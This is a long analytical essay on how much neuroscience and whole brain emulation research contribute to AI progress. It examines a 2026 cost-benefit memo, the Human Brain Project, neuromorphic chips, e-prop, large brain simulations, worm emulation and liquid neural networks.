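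The dopamine result may also have helped AI by supporting an algorithm that engineers had already proposed. Gershman suggests that when neuroscientists find evidence of such an algorithm in the brain, it is a fairly good sign that the algorithm is on the right track. Brain research would then help engineers choose among ideas they already have. An accurate emulation could help with this, because researchers could search it for a proposed algorithm far more easily than they could search a living animal's brain.

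### An idea that went from AI to neuroscience

Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates only the average future reward for each state. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed a version called distributional reinforcement learning, which learns how likely each possible future reward is. It improved performance on Atari video games. Some of the same researchers then investigated, with neuroscientists at Harvard, whether brains might do this too.

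A group of simple learners can represent a range of possible rewards if some are more optimistic than others. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal chances. A learner that reacts equally to good and bad surprises will settle on an estimate of 5. One that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises will settle on 7.5, where the upward pull of a win (3 × 2.5) balances the downward pull of a loss (1 × 7.5). One with the opposite bias will settle on 2.5. Together, the three estimates give some information about the spread of rewards, which the average alone does not.

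The team reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice differ in this way. When the size of a reward varied unpredictably, one neuron could signal that a reward was better than expected while another signalled that the same reward was worse. The researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards on offer from the neurons' activity. Neuroscientists had been able to make such recordings for years, but the older theory gave them little reason to treat the differences between cells as more than noise.

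### Does neuroscience still have much to offer?

Many neuroscientists give their field more credit in this history. In a 2017 survey, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues traced reinforcement learning to research on animal learning. They traced experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again later, to theories of memory. They concluded that a better understanding of brains could be vital for building intelligent machines.

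In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Anthony Zador and colleagues called neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must deal with the physical world as skilfully as its living counterpart. They reasoned that games and language are recent human specialities, whereas the abilities all animals share have evolved over more than 500 million years.

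*NeuroAI and Beyond*, a newer statement whose many authors again include Zador, identifies three weaknesses in current AI: it struggles with physical tasks, most deployed systems stop learning after training, and it needs a lot of energy and data. The paper attributes these weaknesses to AI's basic design and argues that larger models alone are unlikely to fix them. It also argues that neuroscience has become much more useful because researchers now have the fly's complete connectome, probes that record from thousands of neurons at once, and tools that switch chosen types of cell on or off.

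The claim about better tools is the most relevant to emulation, because emulation researchers depend on two of these tools, but it is mostly a prediction. The past transfers that *NeuroAI and Beyond* cites, such as artificial neurons and convolutional networks, are decades older than the tools. The paper also traces a more recent idea, the attention mechanism in transformers (the networks behind today's language models), to the principle that the cortex directs its limited resources to relevant inputs. But that principle is so general that an engineer could arrive at it without knowing anything about the cortex. The Transmitter essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as notably unlike brains, since they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

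Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes preliminary work from 2024 by Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University, in which networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. Ramaswamy also warns that biological detail requires more computing power, so engineers need to find out which details are worth including.

Gershman's deeper objection is that researchers cannot derive a principle from brain data alone. They have to know what kind of structure they are looking for, and that knowledge has usually come from elsewhere. For example, the idea of efficient coding came from information theory, and neuroscientists' models of how the brain accumulates evidence came from statistics. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a 2022 conversation among researchers, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou similarly says that neuroscience can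 suggest what to try, but engineers usually need mathematics to work out how.

If Gershman is right, researchers without a good theory of learning couldn't work out how a brain learns, even from a complete connectome. That would be a serious problem for the hope that emulation will produce new AI algorithms. However, researchers could also experiment on a working emulation by removing a mechanism, running the model again and seeing which abilities it loses, and they could repeat this thousands of times. They would still need ideas about what to remove, but they could discard bad ideas much faster than they can with animals.

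### An estimate of what emulation research would add

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to quantify this. Its author is probably Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, gives the author's username as djbinder, and the forum profile under that name describes the same career as the biography in AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*. The author presents the estimate as rough, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix that contains it.

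The estimate begins with a list of 20 innovations. "Strong" means that neuroscience directly caused the innovation. "Weak" means that neuroscience has some connection to it, but engineering or mathematics alone would plausibly have produced the same innovation.

| Influence of neuroscience | Number | Innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | The neural network concept (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
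| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning (1988), networks with feedback loops (1990), experience replay (1992), units that output zero for any negative input (2011), attention (2014) |
| None | 13 | Including backpropagation (1986), dropout (2012), transformers (2017), diffusion models for making images (2020) and training on human feedback (2022) |

Binder infers from this that neuroscience accounts for 20 percent of AI progress over the field's whole history (on a generous reading), about 5 percent over the past 15 years, and almost none over the past five. Spending also suggests a low figure. The memo estimates that $100–200 billion a year goes to AI research and $2–4 billion, or about 2 percent as much, to basic neuroscience relevant to computation. Binder settles on an average of 3 percent but considers zero the most likely single value.

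The second number is the share of relevant neuroscience that an extra $100 million would represent. The memo's estimate is 7 percent, based on annual spending of $1–2 billion. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021, and 0.21 percent of a year is about 0.8 days.

The memo's table labels this as the gain "per year of AI timeline", which is misleading because the gain doesn't depend on the timeline's length. Suppose human-level AI is T years away and neuroscience supplies a share F of the progress towards it, saving F × T years. If the field spends A dollars a year, a single investment of I dollars makes up I/(A × T) of its spending over that period. The gain is F × T × I/(A × T), which simplifies to F × I/A. A single investment of $100 million therefore brings AI forward by about 0.8 days in total, whether AI is five years away or fifty. Gaining 0.8 days for every year of waiting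 would require spending $100 million every year.

Binder also considers the possibility that AI lacks some fundamental idea, that progress will stall without it, and that brain research is the quickest way to find it. If there is a 20 percent chance of such a discovery per decade, and it would save five years, neuroscience saves an average of one year per decade, or 10 percent. The calculation then gives 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007 of a year, or 2.6 days. Adding the original 3 percent raises this to 3.3 days. The 2.6 days is an average that comes from about a 1 in 700 chance of gaining five years.

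### Are the classifications fair?

Some of the memo's ratings are debatable. It lists dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, as owing nothing to neuroscience, but Hassabis and colleagues linked it to the randomness with which real neurons fire. They also gave theories of memory more credit for experience replay than the memo's rating of "weak". The memo also counts every innovation equally, although nearly all the others on its list depend on neural networks.

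In other respects, the memo gives neuroscience generous credit. It counts convolutional networks as a strong case, even though their most useful feature contradicts the biology. It also gives partial credit for temporal-difference learning, which came mainly from psychology. The memo seems to classify backpropagation correctly, since Quanta Magazine also describes it as not directly based on neuroscience. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* says that psychologists helped to develop backpropagation, but a psychologist can invent an algorithm without using any finding about brains. The memo's claim about the past five years is hard to assess because its list contains only one innovation from that period.

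The classifications hardly affect the conclusion. If temporal-difference learning, experience replay, attention and dropout were upgraded to "strong", neuroscience would get credit for 6 of the 20. Applying that 30 percent share to future progress would give a gain of about eight days. Crediting neuroscience with all progress in AI would raise the gain to only 26 days. The gain from $100 million is small in this calculation because the world spends far more than that on neuroscience.

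That makes the spending figure important, and the memo isn't consistent about it. It uses $2–4 billion a year when estimating neuroscience's share of AI progress, $1–2 billion in the next step, and elsewhere repeats the 2025 emulation survey's figure of $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The alternatives give these results:

| Assumption | Share of AI progress | $100 million as a share of yearly spending | Days gained |
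|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's low case | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Memo's central case | 3% | 7% | 0.8 |
| Memo's high case | 10% | 10% | 3.7 |
| Missing breakthrough | 10% | 7% | 2.6 |
| Central case, field spends $3 billion | 3% | 3.3% | 0.4 |
| Central case, field spends $0.5 billion | 3% | 20% | 2.2 |

The argument from spending is weaker than the list of innovations. Binder reasons that if neuroscience contributed much more than its share of spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. Binder concedes that companies may neglect basic research because they want quick returns. Another explanation is that neuroscientists usually publish what they find, so a company that paid for a discovery would also be paying for its competitors to have it. Low spending may therefore be weak evidence about the value of the research.

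The estimate may also be too high, because it ignores delay. Hubel and Wiesel published their study of 303 cells 27 years before Le Cun and colleagues described their zip code reader. Binder thinks human-level AI is probably five to ten years away. If that is right and neuroscience again takes close to 27 years to influence AI, money spent on it now will contribute nothing before human-level AI arrives. AI tools for analysing brain data could shorten the delay a great deal, but nobody knows by how much.

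### Is emulation research like average neuroscience?

The calculation treats a dollar spent on emulation as equal to a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience, but it may be worth less to AI. Much of the money would go on microscopes, tissue processing and tracing, and the resulting models usually leave out learning. A team could also finish an emulation without understanding it. The earlier work that AI borrowed from was cheaper and simpler. Image-recognition networks drew on recordings from one neuron at a time, and reward learning drew on mathematics and animal behaviour.

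*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the opposite view, arguing that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problems on the way to emulation would be bad for safety, because extracting some of the brain's capabilities is much easier than copying a whole person. If so, emulation research is unusually useful to AI developers long before it succeeds. Supporters could add that neuroscientists have already studied single neurons closely, and that the ideas still missing are more likely to concern whole circuits and how they change.

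For $100 million to bring AI forward by a month, emulation research would have to be about 40 times as useful to AI, per dollar, as average neuroscience, or about 12 times with the missing-breakthrough figure. Neither history gives reason to expect a ratio that high, but 12 is conceivable if AI lacks an idea that only detailed models of brains can supply.

An extreme case shows how much the result depends on this. Suppose that only emulation research could find the missing idea, and that it had the full 20 percent chance of doing so per decade on a budget of $30 million a year. (Binder puts current spending in the low tens of millions.) An extra $100 million would then increase the decade's budget by a third. If the chance of success grew in proportion, it would rise by almost 7 percentage points, and the expected gain would be about four months. That is over a hundred times Binder's central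 estimate, but it assumes that a very small field could achieve a great deal.

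## The Human Brain Project and simulations at the scale of a human brain

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and initially aimed to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. With about €607 million in funding, it was the largest programme to pursue that aim, so its record is some of the best evidence on whether brain simulation does more for AI than average neuroscience does.

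### From the Blue Brain Project to a European programme

The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project, a predecessor of the Human Brain Project, in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The team first modelled a cortical column from a newborn rat, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall that contains a few tens of thousands of cells. In 2008 they gave the model a simulated electrical pulse. Spikes spread between its layers and oscillated, as they do in slices of living tissue, although nobody had programmed that pattern. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that the project later published partial models of the rat brain with up to 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2 percent of the 200 million neurons in a rat's brain.

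*A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, Markram's 2012 article in Scientific American, set out the plan to simulate a human brain. Critics had objected that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Markram agreed, and proposed instead to find the rules by which a brain builds itself, such as which types of cell grow where and which of them connect. A supercomputer would then use those rules to generate the wiring.

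Even if this had worked, the rules would have produced a generic brain, unchanged by experience. Markram accepted that the first simulations would not develop as a child does, and that the team would still have to build the mechanisms for plasticity. The crucial test would come later, when researchers gave the model a virtual body and tried to teach it skills.

Markram expected the first human brain simulations by about 2020, and thought the brain's wiring plan would inspire "brainlike computers and intelligent robots". A brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas the next generation of supercomputers would need about 20 megawatts, a million times as much. The grant proposal spoke of ultimately emulating "the computational capabilities of the brain". But *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review for the European Commission, points out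 that the proposal did not mention AI by name.

### The 2014 dispute and what the money bought

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the project's research on cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists, and later several hundred, signed a letter to the European Commission protesting the project's management and scientific direction. After mediation, outside experts and project members recommended that the project set fewer, more achievable goals and bring back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger one. The project then put more effort into shared research tools.

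The EU had promised the Human Brain Project €1 billion. The project received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but the project's brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, says the figure includes contributions from partners.

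When the project ended in 2023, it had not simulated a whole human brain at the level of cells. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, complained, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The project had produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and simulation software. A clinical trial with 356 patients was testing whether personalised brain models could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures.

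The project eventually took up AI. Its researchers developed learning rules that might work in real neurons, models of memory and attention, and controllers for robots. Pipa and colleagues praise the project's scientific progress overall, but call the AI work "quite fragmented" and say it had little direct impact on the applications the proposal had foreseen. Small groups ran separate experiments, and few of the results had reached EBRAINS. The project's clearest contributions to AI were neuromorphic chips and a learning rule called e-prop.

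### How SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS work

In an ordinary AI network, a layer of 1,000 units feeding another 1,000 has a million connections, and a graphics processor (GPU) usually calculates all of them at every step. If the units are spiking neurons and only 50 in the first layer fire, a neuromorphic chip can process just the 50,000 connections that carry a spike. Energy use may not fall by the same proportion, because GPUs are extremely efficient at large, regular calculations.

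SpiNNaker, which began as a British project, simulates neurons on many small digital processors of the kind used in phones. Each processor runs the software for a group of neurons. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a tiny message identifying it. The processors that simulate its target neurons look up the strength of each synapse and add the right amount to each target's input. The system advances in one-millisecond steps and keeps pace with real time. Because the neurons are software, researchers can change how they behave or learn without building a new chip.

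BrainScaleS uses physical circuits in place of most of this calculation. The voltage V of a simple model neuron follows the equation C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I, where C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, g is the rate at which charge leaks away, E is the resting voltage and I is the incoming current. An electrical circuit with a capacitor and a leak obeys the same equation, so its voltage changes as the model neuron's would and can be measured. The circuits are tiny and run about 10,000 times faster than real neurons, so they could simulate a day of brain activity in about nine seconds. This speed is useful for studying slow learning. But no two analogue circuits are exactly alike, so users have to calibrate them.

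Both systems existed before the Human Brain Project. The project paid for software that let outside researchers use them, and it supported a second generation of each. SpiNNaker2 has 152 processors on each chip, compared with 18 on the original, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). SpiNNcloud Systems, a spin-off from the Technical University of Dresden, sells the technology and has run pilot projects with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon.

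### Do the chips save energy?

Two recent papers compare SpiNNaker2 with GPUs. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) covers a language model and two ways of training spiking networks. *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025) covers the simple control problems of balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm.

| Task | GPU used for comparison | Energy used by SpiNNaker2 |
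|---|---|---|
| Running a language model on one input at a time | A GPU running the same task | 1/18 as much |
| Balancing a pole and swinging up an arm | Nvidia GTX 1650 | As little as 1/32 |
| Training with EventProp, a form of backpropagation for spikes | Nvidia RTX 4070 | 31 percent per training step |
| Training with e-prop | Nvidia V100 | 1/8, allowing for how much of each device was in use |

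These savings are impressive, but the comparisons favour SpiNNaker2 in some ways. An AI company running a popular language model handles many requests together, so the GPU can use the model's weights for many users each time it fetches them from memory. Testing one input at a time removes the GPU's advantage from doing this. The V100 dates from 2017, and the GTX 1650 was an inexpensive card from 2019. With e-prop, SpiNNaker2 was also much slower than the V100.

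Moving data on and off the chip can also use a lot of energy. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports clear savings in time and energy while the network was running, but the single-chip SpiNNaker2 system used 10 to 100 times as much energy as the ordinary processors for this data transfer. This would matter little for a sensor that loads one network and runs it for months, but it could cancel the savings for a computer that keeps switching between short jobs.

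Neuromorphic chips don't make a network more accurate. If a GPU and a neuromorphic chip run the same trained network, their answers should differ only because of rounding and other hardware imprecision. In the control experiments, for example, the researchers trained the networks first and then rounded their weights to fit SpiNNaker2. Any larger loss of accuracy comes from choosing a different kind of network or a different learning rule.

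### E-prop and ordinary training

In 2020, Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published e-prop, a method for training spiking networks that have feedback loops. The usual method, backpropagation through time, records what every neuron did at every moment, then works backwards through the recording to find which connections caused the errors. A brain has no obvious way to do this. The recording also grows with the length of the input, which makes the method awkward to run on a small chip.

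E-prop works forwards instead. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of how much it has recently influenced the neuron it feeds. For a synapse from neuron i to neuron j, the simplest version first tracks the incoming spikes:

r_i(t) = α r_i(t − 1) + z_i(t)

Here z_i(t) is 1 if neuron i fires at time t and 0 otherwise, and α sets how slowly the record fades. The trace e_ji(t) is r_i(t) multiplied by a number that is largest when neuron j is close to firing, because a small change in the synapse matters most then. The network also sends neuron j a learning signal L_j(t), based on the current errors in its output. The synapse then changes by −η L_j(t) e_ji(t), where η is the learning rate.

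Suppose α is 0.9 and neuron i fired once, ten steps ago. The record of that firing has faded to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If neuron j is close to firing and the multiplier is 1, the trace is also 0.35. With a learning signal of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the synapse weakens by 0.007. This correction can happen immediately, without replaying the network's past activity. For longer memories, Bellec and colleagues added neurons that become harder to excite after firing and recover slowly, which makes the traces last much longer.

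However, e-prop ignores some indirect effects. A spike may cause a later error by setting off a chain of other neurons, and the trace does not follow the whole chain. On a test of recognising speech sounds, e-prop did almost as well as backpropagation through time. It also learned to play simple Atari games and to do a task that required remembering earlier cues.

E-prop is an example of the learning-rule route from brain research to AI, and its main benefit is making learning on low-power chips more practical. But brain simulation contributed little to it. It came from combining calculus with the general idea that synapses keep temporary traces of their activity. Engineers had also known since 1989 how to train recurrent networks forwards in time, using an exact method that is too slow for large networks. They could plausibly have reached something like e-prop by looking for a faster approximation,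 though the biology suggested which terms to leave out.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Other groups have since come closer to Markram's original goal, at least in size. The best-known simulation is the Digital Brain from Fudan University in Shanghai, which Lu, Du and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) describe in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. *CerebroSim* reports a newer Chinese simulation with about twice as many synapses. In Europe, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) tested software for networks the size of the human cortex in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with much more detail in each neuron.

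| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain, China | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| CerebroSim, China | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 11.2 million processor cores |
| European test network | About 230 million | About 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex, Japan | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 computers linked together |

The European figures are for the largest network the team ran. The team estimates that the same method could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Futurism reported that the team had already done this, but in the paper it is a projection.

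The Digital Brain took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, depending on how often the neurons fired. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the main obstacles for simulations of this size are memory and the speed of communication between processors, and adding calculating power would not remove them.

### Why size did not produce ability

The wiring of the Digital Brain comes from scans of one of the researchers. The scans estimate how strongly each pair of 23,863 small blocks of the brain is connected. Only about 0.72 percent of the pairs have any measured connection, so roughly 4 million numbers describe the long-range wiring of a model with 47.8 trillion synapses, or about one number for every 10 million synapses. The scans also can't show which way signals travel. The software chose individual connections at random within these limits, so the model contains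 almost nothing that the researcher had learned.

CerebroSim has the same problem. Its fixed synapses have random strengths, so the software can save memory by discarding them and regenerating them from a formula when needed. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. Regeneration wouldn't work for synapses shaped by years of learning, because no short formula would recreate them.

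The Digital Brain closely matched its subject's resting brain scans, with an average correlation of 0.93. But Lu and colleagues had continually adjusted the model to follow those same scans, so the match shows that the model is flexible enough to fit them and is little evidence of whether it works like a brain. They made the adjustments on a version with 200 million neurons and found that larger versions gave very similar scan signals, so this test can't show that the other 85.8 billion neurons in the full-size model contributed anything.

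They also report that the model performed a visual task. The subject rated how pleasant 30 pictures were, from 0 to 10. The model had no working eye, so the team used scans of the subject's visual cortex to calculate what signals to feed into the model. They then trained a formula to predict the ratings from the subject's real brain activity and applied it to the model's activity. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings, which means they explained about a third of the variation in the ratings.

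This result is less impressive than it sounds, because everything the model received about the pictures had already passed through the subject's brain. The model itself never processed a picture or chose a rating. The experiment may show something about how signals spread between brain regions, but the team would have to compare the model with a version whose wiring was scrambled to show that the realistic wiring helped.

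Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, argues that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. This is true in AI, where larger language models have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, but those models were trained. A language model with a trillion random weights produces gibberish, and a model brain with random synapses and no way to learn has much the same problem. Size would help more in a model that had either the measured wiring of an experienced brain or a good learning rule and enough experience to learn from.

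Large simulations are also hard to improve by trial and error. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that running detailed spiking models repeatedly with different settings takes a lot of computation, and that the models are difficult to fit to an individual. Training an AI system requires a huge number of small adjustments, so a simulation that needs a supercomputer for each run is a poor starting point for building one.

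### Were the tools the real product?

Defenders of the Human Brain Project think critics judge it by Markram's promise instead of by what it built. By the end of the project, its EBRAINS platform had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions, and the project had produced more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool and defended gathering data before scientists know exactly which questions it will answer. The European Commission gave EBRAINS another €38 million in 2024.

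This is a reasonable defence of the project as neuroscience, though Fred Wolf, who left after signing the protest letter, would still have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. The case for its value to AI rests mostly on the chips, and the project deserves only part of the credit for those because it invented neither system. The chips also didn't keep their lead in at least one test. SpiNNaker was the first machine to simulate a standard model of a small piece of cortex in real time, but groups using GPUs and supercomputers soon matched it with newer technology.

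The developers of the CerebroSim simulation software suggest that their methods for handling scattered messages and memory could also speed up sparse AI networks, in which most of the possible connections are missing. This would not make the networks more human-like, because the methods solve a computing problem.

So far, some of the most ambitious AI work linked to the project's brain mapping has aimed to advance neuroscience rather than AI. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes CytoNet, an AI model meant to help neuroscientists analyse brain tissue. The Jülich brain atlas team trained it on images from 21 post-mortem brains, using 4,096 NVIDIA processors for just under five days.

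## The roundworm and liquid neural networks

Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* for four decades, which the builders of human-scale simulations lacked, but they still have no emulation of the worm. However, equations written to describe the worm's synapses became the basis of "liquid" neural networks, a type of AI model. Several of the inventors later founded Liquid AI, an American company whose language models run on phones and laptops.

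### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count, or 300 according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The 1986 map took 15 years to make and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It combines data from several worms, which is a problem because two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

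A model also needs the electrical properties of each cell. To measure these, researchers have to dissect the worm and record from one or a few cells at a time. As a result, they have data on only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry current in and out of a neuron. Modellers fill the gaps with values from similar channels in other species. The worm also uses more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules whose effects can take seconds to hours. None of the simulations in the 2025 survey includes them.

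OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, connected a model nervous system to a simulated body. In its early versions, signals passed only from the neurons to the muscles, so the nervous system received no feedback from the body's movements. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it reproduces the zigzag path a worm follows towards an attractive chemical. Removing the model's synapses or gap junctions impaired its forward movement.

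BAAIWorm is still far from an emulation. It includes less than half of the worm's neurons, and its developers checked only five of them against direct electrical recordings. They adjusted the synapses until the model reproduced the correlations between real neurons, so the match is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, as it was for the Digital Brain. The synapses then stay fixed, so BAAIWorm can't learn, whereas a living worm can learn to approach a smell it has encountered with food. BAAIWorm also draws on data from many worms, so it doesn't represent any individual. It nevertheless appears to have remained the most advanced simulation of a whole worm in 2026.

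Another group trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology, which makes the result a digital twin. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving at the same rate as more data is added.

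### From worm synapses to liquid time constants

Liquid networks build on an older design, the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CT-RNN). It has feedback loops, and the activity x of each unit changes smoothly:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I)

Here, I is the input, f is a function the network learns, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the unit's activity fades. Once training ends, τ stays the same whatever the input.

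Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) introduced a version with a variable time constant in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*. The standard form comes from Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

The extra terms come from a model of a chemical synapse. When the sending neuron releases its transmitter, channels open in the receiving neuron and a current flows. This current is f × (A − x), where f represents how many channels are open, x is the receiving neuron's voltage, and A is the voltage at which the current stops. Adding this current to the neuron's ordinary leak, −x/τ, gives the liquid equation.

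The synapses now affect how fast the neuron responds. The neuron's effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. With no input, f is 0 and the time constant is 1 second. If a strong input raises f to 3 per second, the time constant falls to a quarter of a second, so the neuron reacts four times faster, and its activity settles at 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 instead of 0.

Only part of this design comes from the worm. The leak is textbook physiology from 1907. For the synaptic term, Hasani and colleagues cite a general textbook and a 1996 simulation of the circuit that makes a worm retreat when something taps its dish. In that kind of model, a synapse responds smoothly to the sending neuron's voltage and doesn't need spikes. This suits the worm because few of its neurons are thought to spike. The training method, backpropagation through time, doesn't come from the worm. Hasani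 and colleagues call the network "loosely inspired by biology".

Hasani and colleagues got a particular formula for input-dependent forgetting from the worm, but engineers already had a similar mechanism. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent network that dates from 1997, uses gates that let the current input control how much the network remembers. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a slightly modified liquid equation contains such a "forget gate".

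Hasani and colleagues tested the liquid network against four other recurrent networks on seven tasks, and it came first on four. Its clearest win was in predicting road traffic, where its squared error was 0.099, compared with 0.169 for the second-placed LSTM. It led by less than 0.1 percentage points in detecting whether a room was occupied. It came last at identifying people's physical activities from sensor data, and it did worse than the LSTM at recognising handwritten digits.

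The liquid network also needed more time and memory than simpler continuous-time models, because a computer has to solve the equation in many small steps. Hasani and colleagues warned that it was not an obvious choice for tasks that require a long memory. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), replaces the small steps with a formula that approximates the solution directly. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), it is as accurate as the original and needs much less computation to run.

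### Steering a car with 19 neurons

The best-known test used liquid neurons to steer a car. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, arranged 19 of them in a sparse network loosely modelled on the general layout of the worm's nervous system. Signals pass from sensory inputs to 12 interneurons, then to 6 command neurons with feedback loops, and then to 1 motor neuron, whose output sets the steering. The network is not connectome-constrained, because it does not copy the connections of particular worm neurons.

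A convolutional network, the design that grew out of research on cats' vision, processed the camera images for the 19 neurons. It reduced each image to 32 features, and 253 synapses connected these features to the steering output. The whole system had 75,000 trainable parameters, according to AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020). A later version of the 19-neuron controller has only 1,833, so nearly all of the 75,000 were probably in the convolutional network.

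The researchers trained the system to imitate human drivers and compared it with a larger convolutional network, an LSTM and a CT-RNN. In a passive test, the networks predicted a human driver's steering from recorded images. In an active test, the networks steered a real car around a private track with narrow roads and no lane markings, while the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the camera images.

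The LSTM did best in the passive test but failed to drive properly when the images were noisy. This can happen because, when a network is actually driving, a small steering error changes the next image, which may lead to a larger error. Lechner said in a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, that noise was "an insurmountable problem" for the other networks but not for the liquid one. However, the researchers did not search exhaustively for the best training settings, so better tuning might have helped the other networks. They also picked by hand which saved version of each network would drive the car.

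Press reports seem to have exaggerated how small the controller was. Yuan (2020) reported on the news site Synced that it was 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN. A fully connected CT-RNN with 64 units and 32 inputs has 64 × (64 + 32) = 6,144 connections, only about 24 times the controller's 253. An LSTM of the same size has four times as many connections as the CT-RNN, or about 97 times the controller's number. Both published ratios appear to be missing a decimal point.

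### What the worm-like wiring added

In the 2020 comparison, the liquid controller differed from the CT-RNN in its type of neuron, its layout and its size, so the result can't show which of these helped. To separate them, Farsang and colleagues tested both types of neuron with worm-like wiring and with full wiring, in which every neuron connects to every other. They ran the tests in a driving simulator built from real road images.

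With clear images, only the fully wired CT-RNN ever left the road, in 2 percent of its winter runs. These are the results with the strongest noise, from 125 runs per network in each season:

| Neurons and wiring | Connections | Trainable parameters | Summer crashes | Winter crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 liquid, worm-like | 444 | 1,833 | 11% | 1% |
| 19 liquid, full | 1,577 | 6,365 | 18% | 2% |
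| 19 CT-RNN, worm-like | 444 | 482 | 20% | 8% |
| 64 CT-RNN, worm-like | 1,700 | 1,828 | 5% | 3% |
| 64 CT-RNN, full | 8,192 | 8,320 | 68% | 25% |

The wiring made a large difference to the 64-neuron CT-RNN, but for liquid neurons, chance could explain the gap between 11 and 18 percent with 125 runs each. The liquid neurons also had no clear advantage in avoiding crashes. A CT-RNN with worm-like wiring and nearly the same number of parameters crashed less often in summer and slightly more often in winter. Liquid neurons did steer more smoothly in most conditions, and their activity followed the curves of the road more closely.

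But "worm-like" wiring differs from full wiring both in having layers that resemble the worm's and in having far fewer connections. Having fewer connections could by itself make a network more robust, because the network would be less able to memorise irrelevant details of the training images. Farsang and colleagues did not include a network with the same number of connections shuffled, which would have tested whether the layers mattered. The study also isn't independent of the 2020 experiment, since four of its six authors worked on both.

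Hasani also argued that people could understand the controller. The researchers could identify what each cell did in any driving decision, and the system attended to the roadside and the horizon. This would help engineers work out why a car's system made a mistake. But 19 neurons of almost any kind are easier to inspect than thousands, and Farsang and colleagues found that worm-like wiring made the activity of CT-RNN neurons easier to interpret too.

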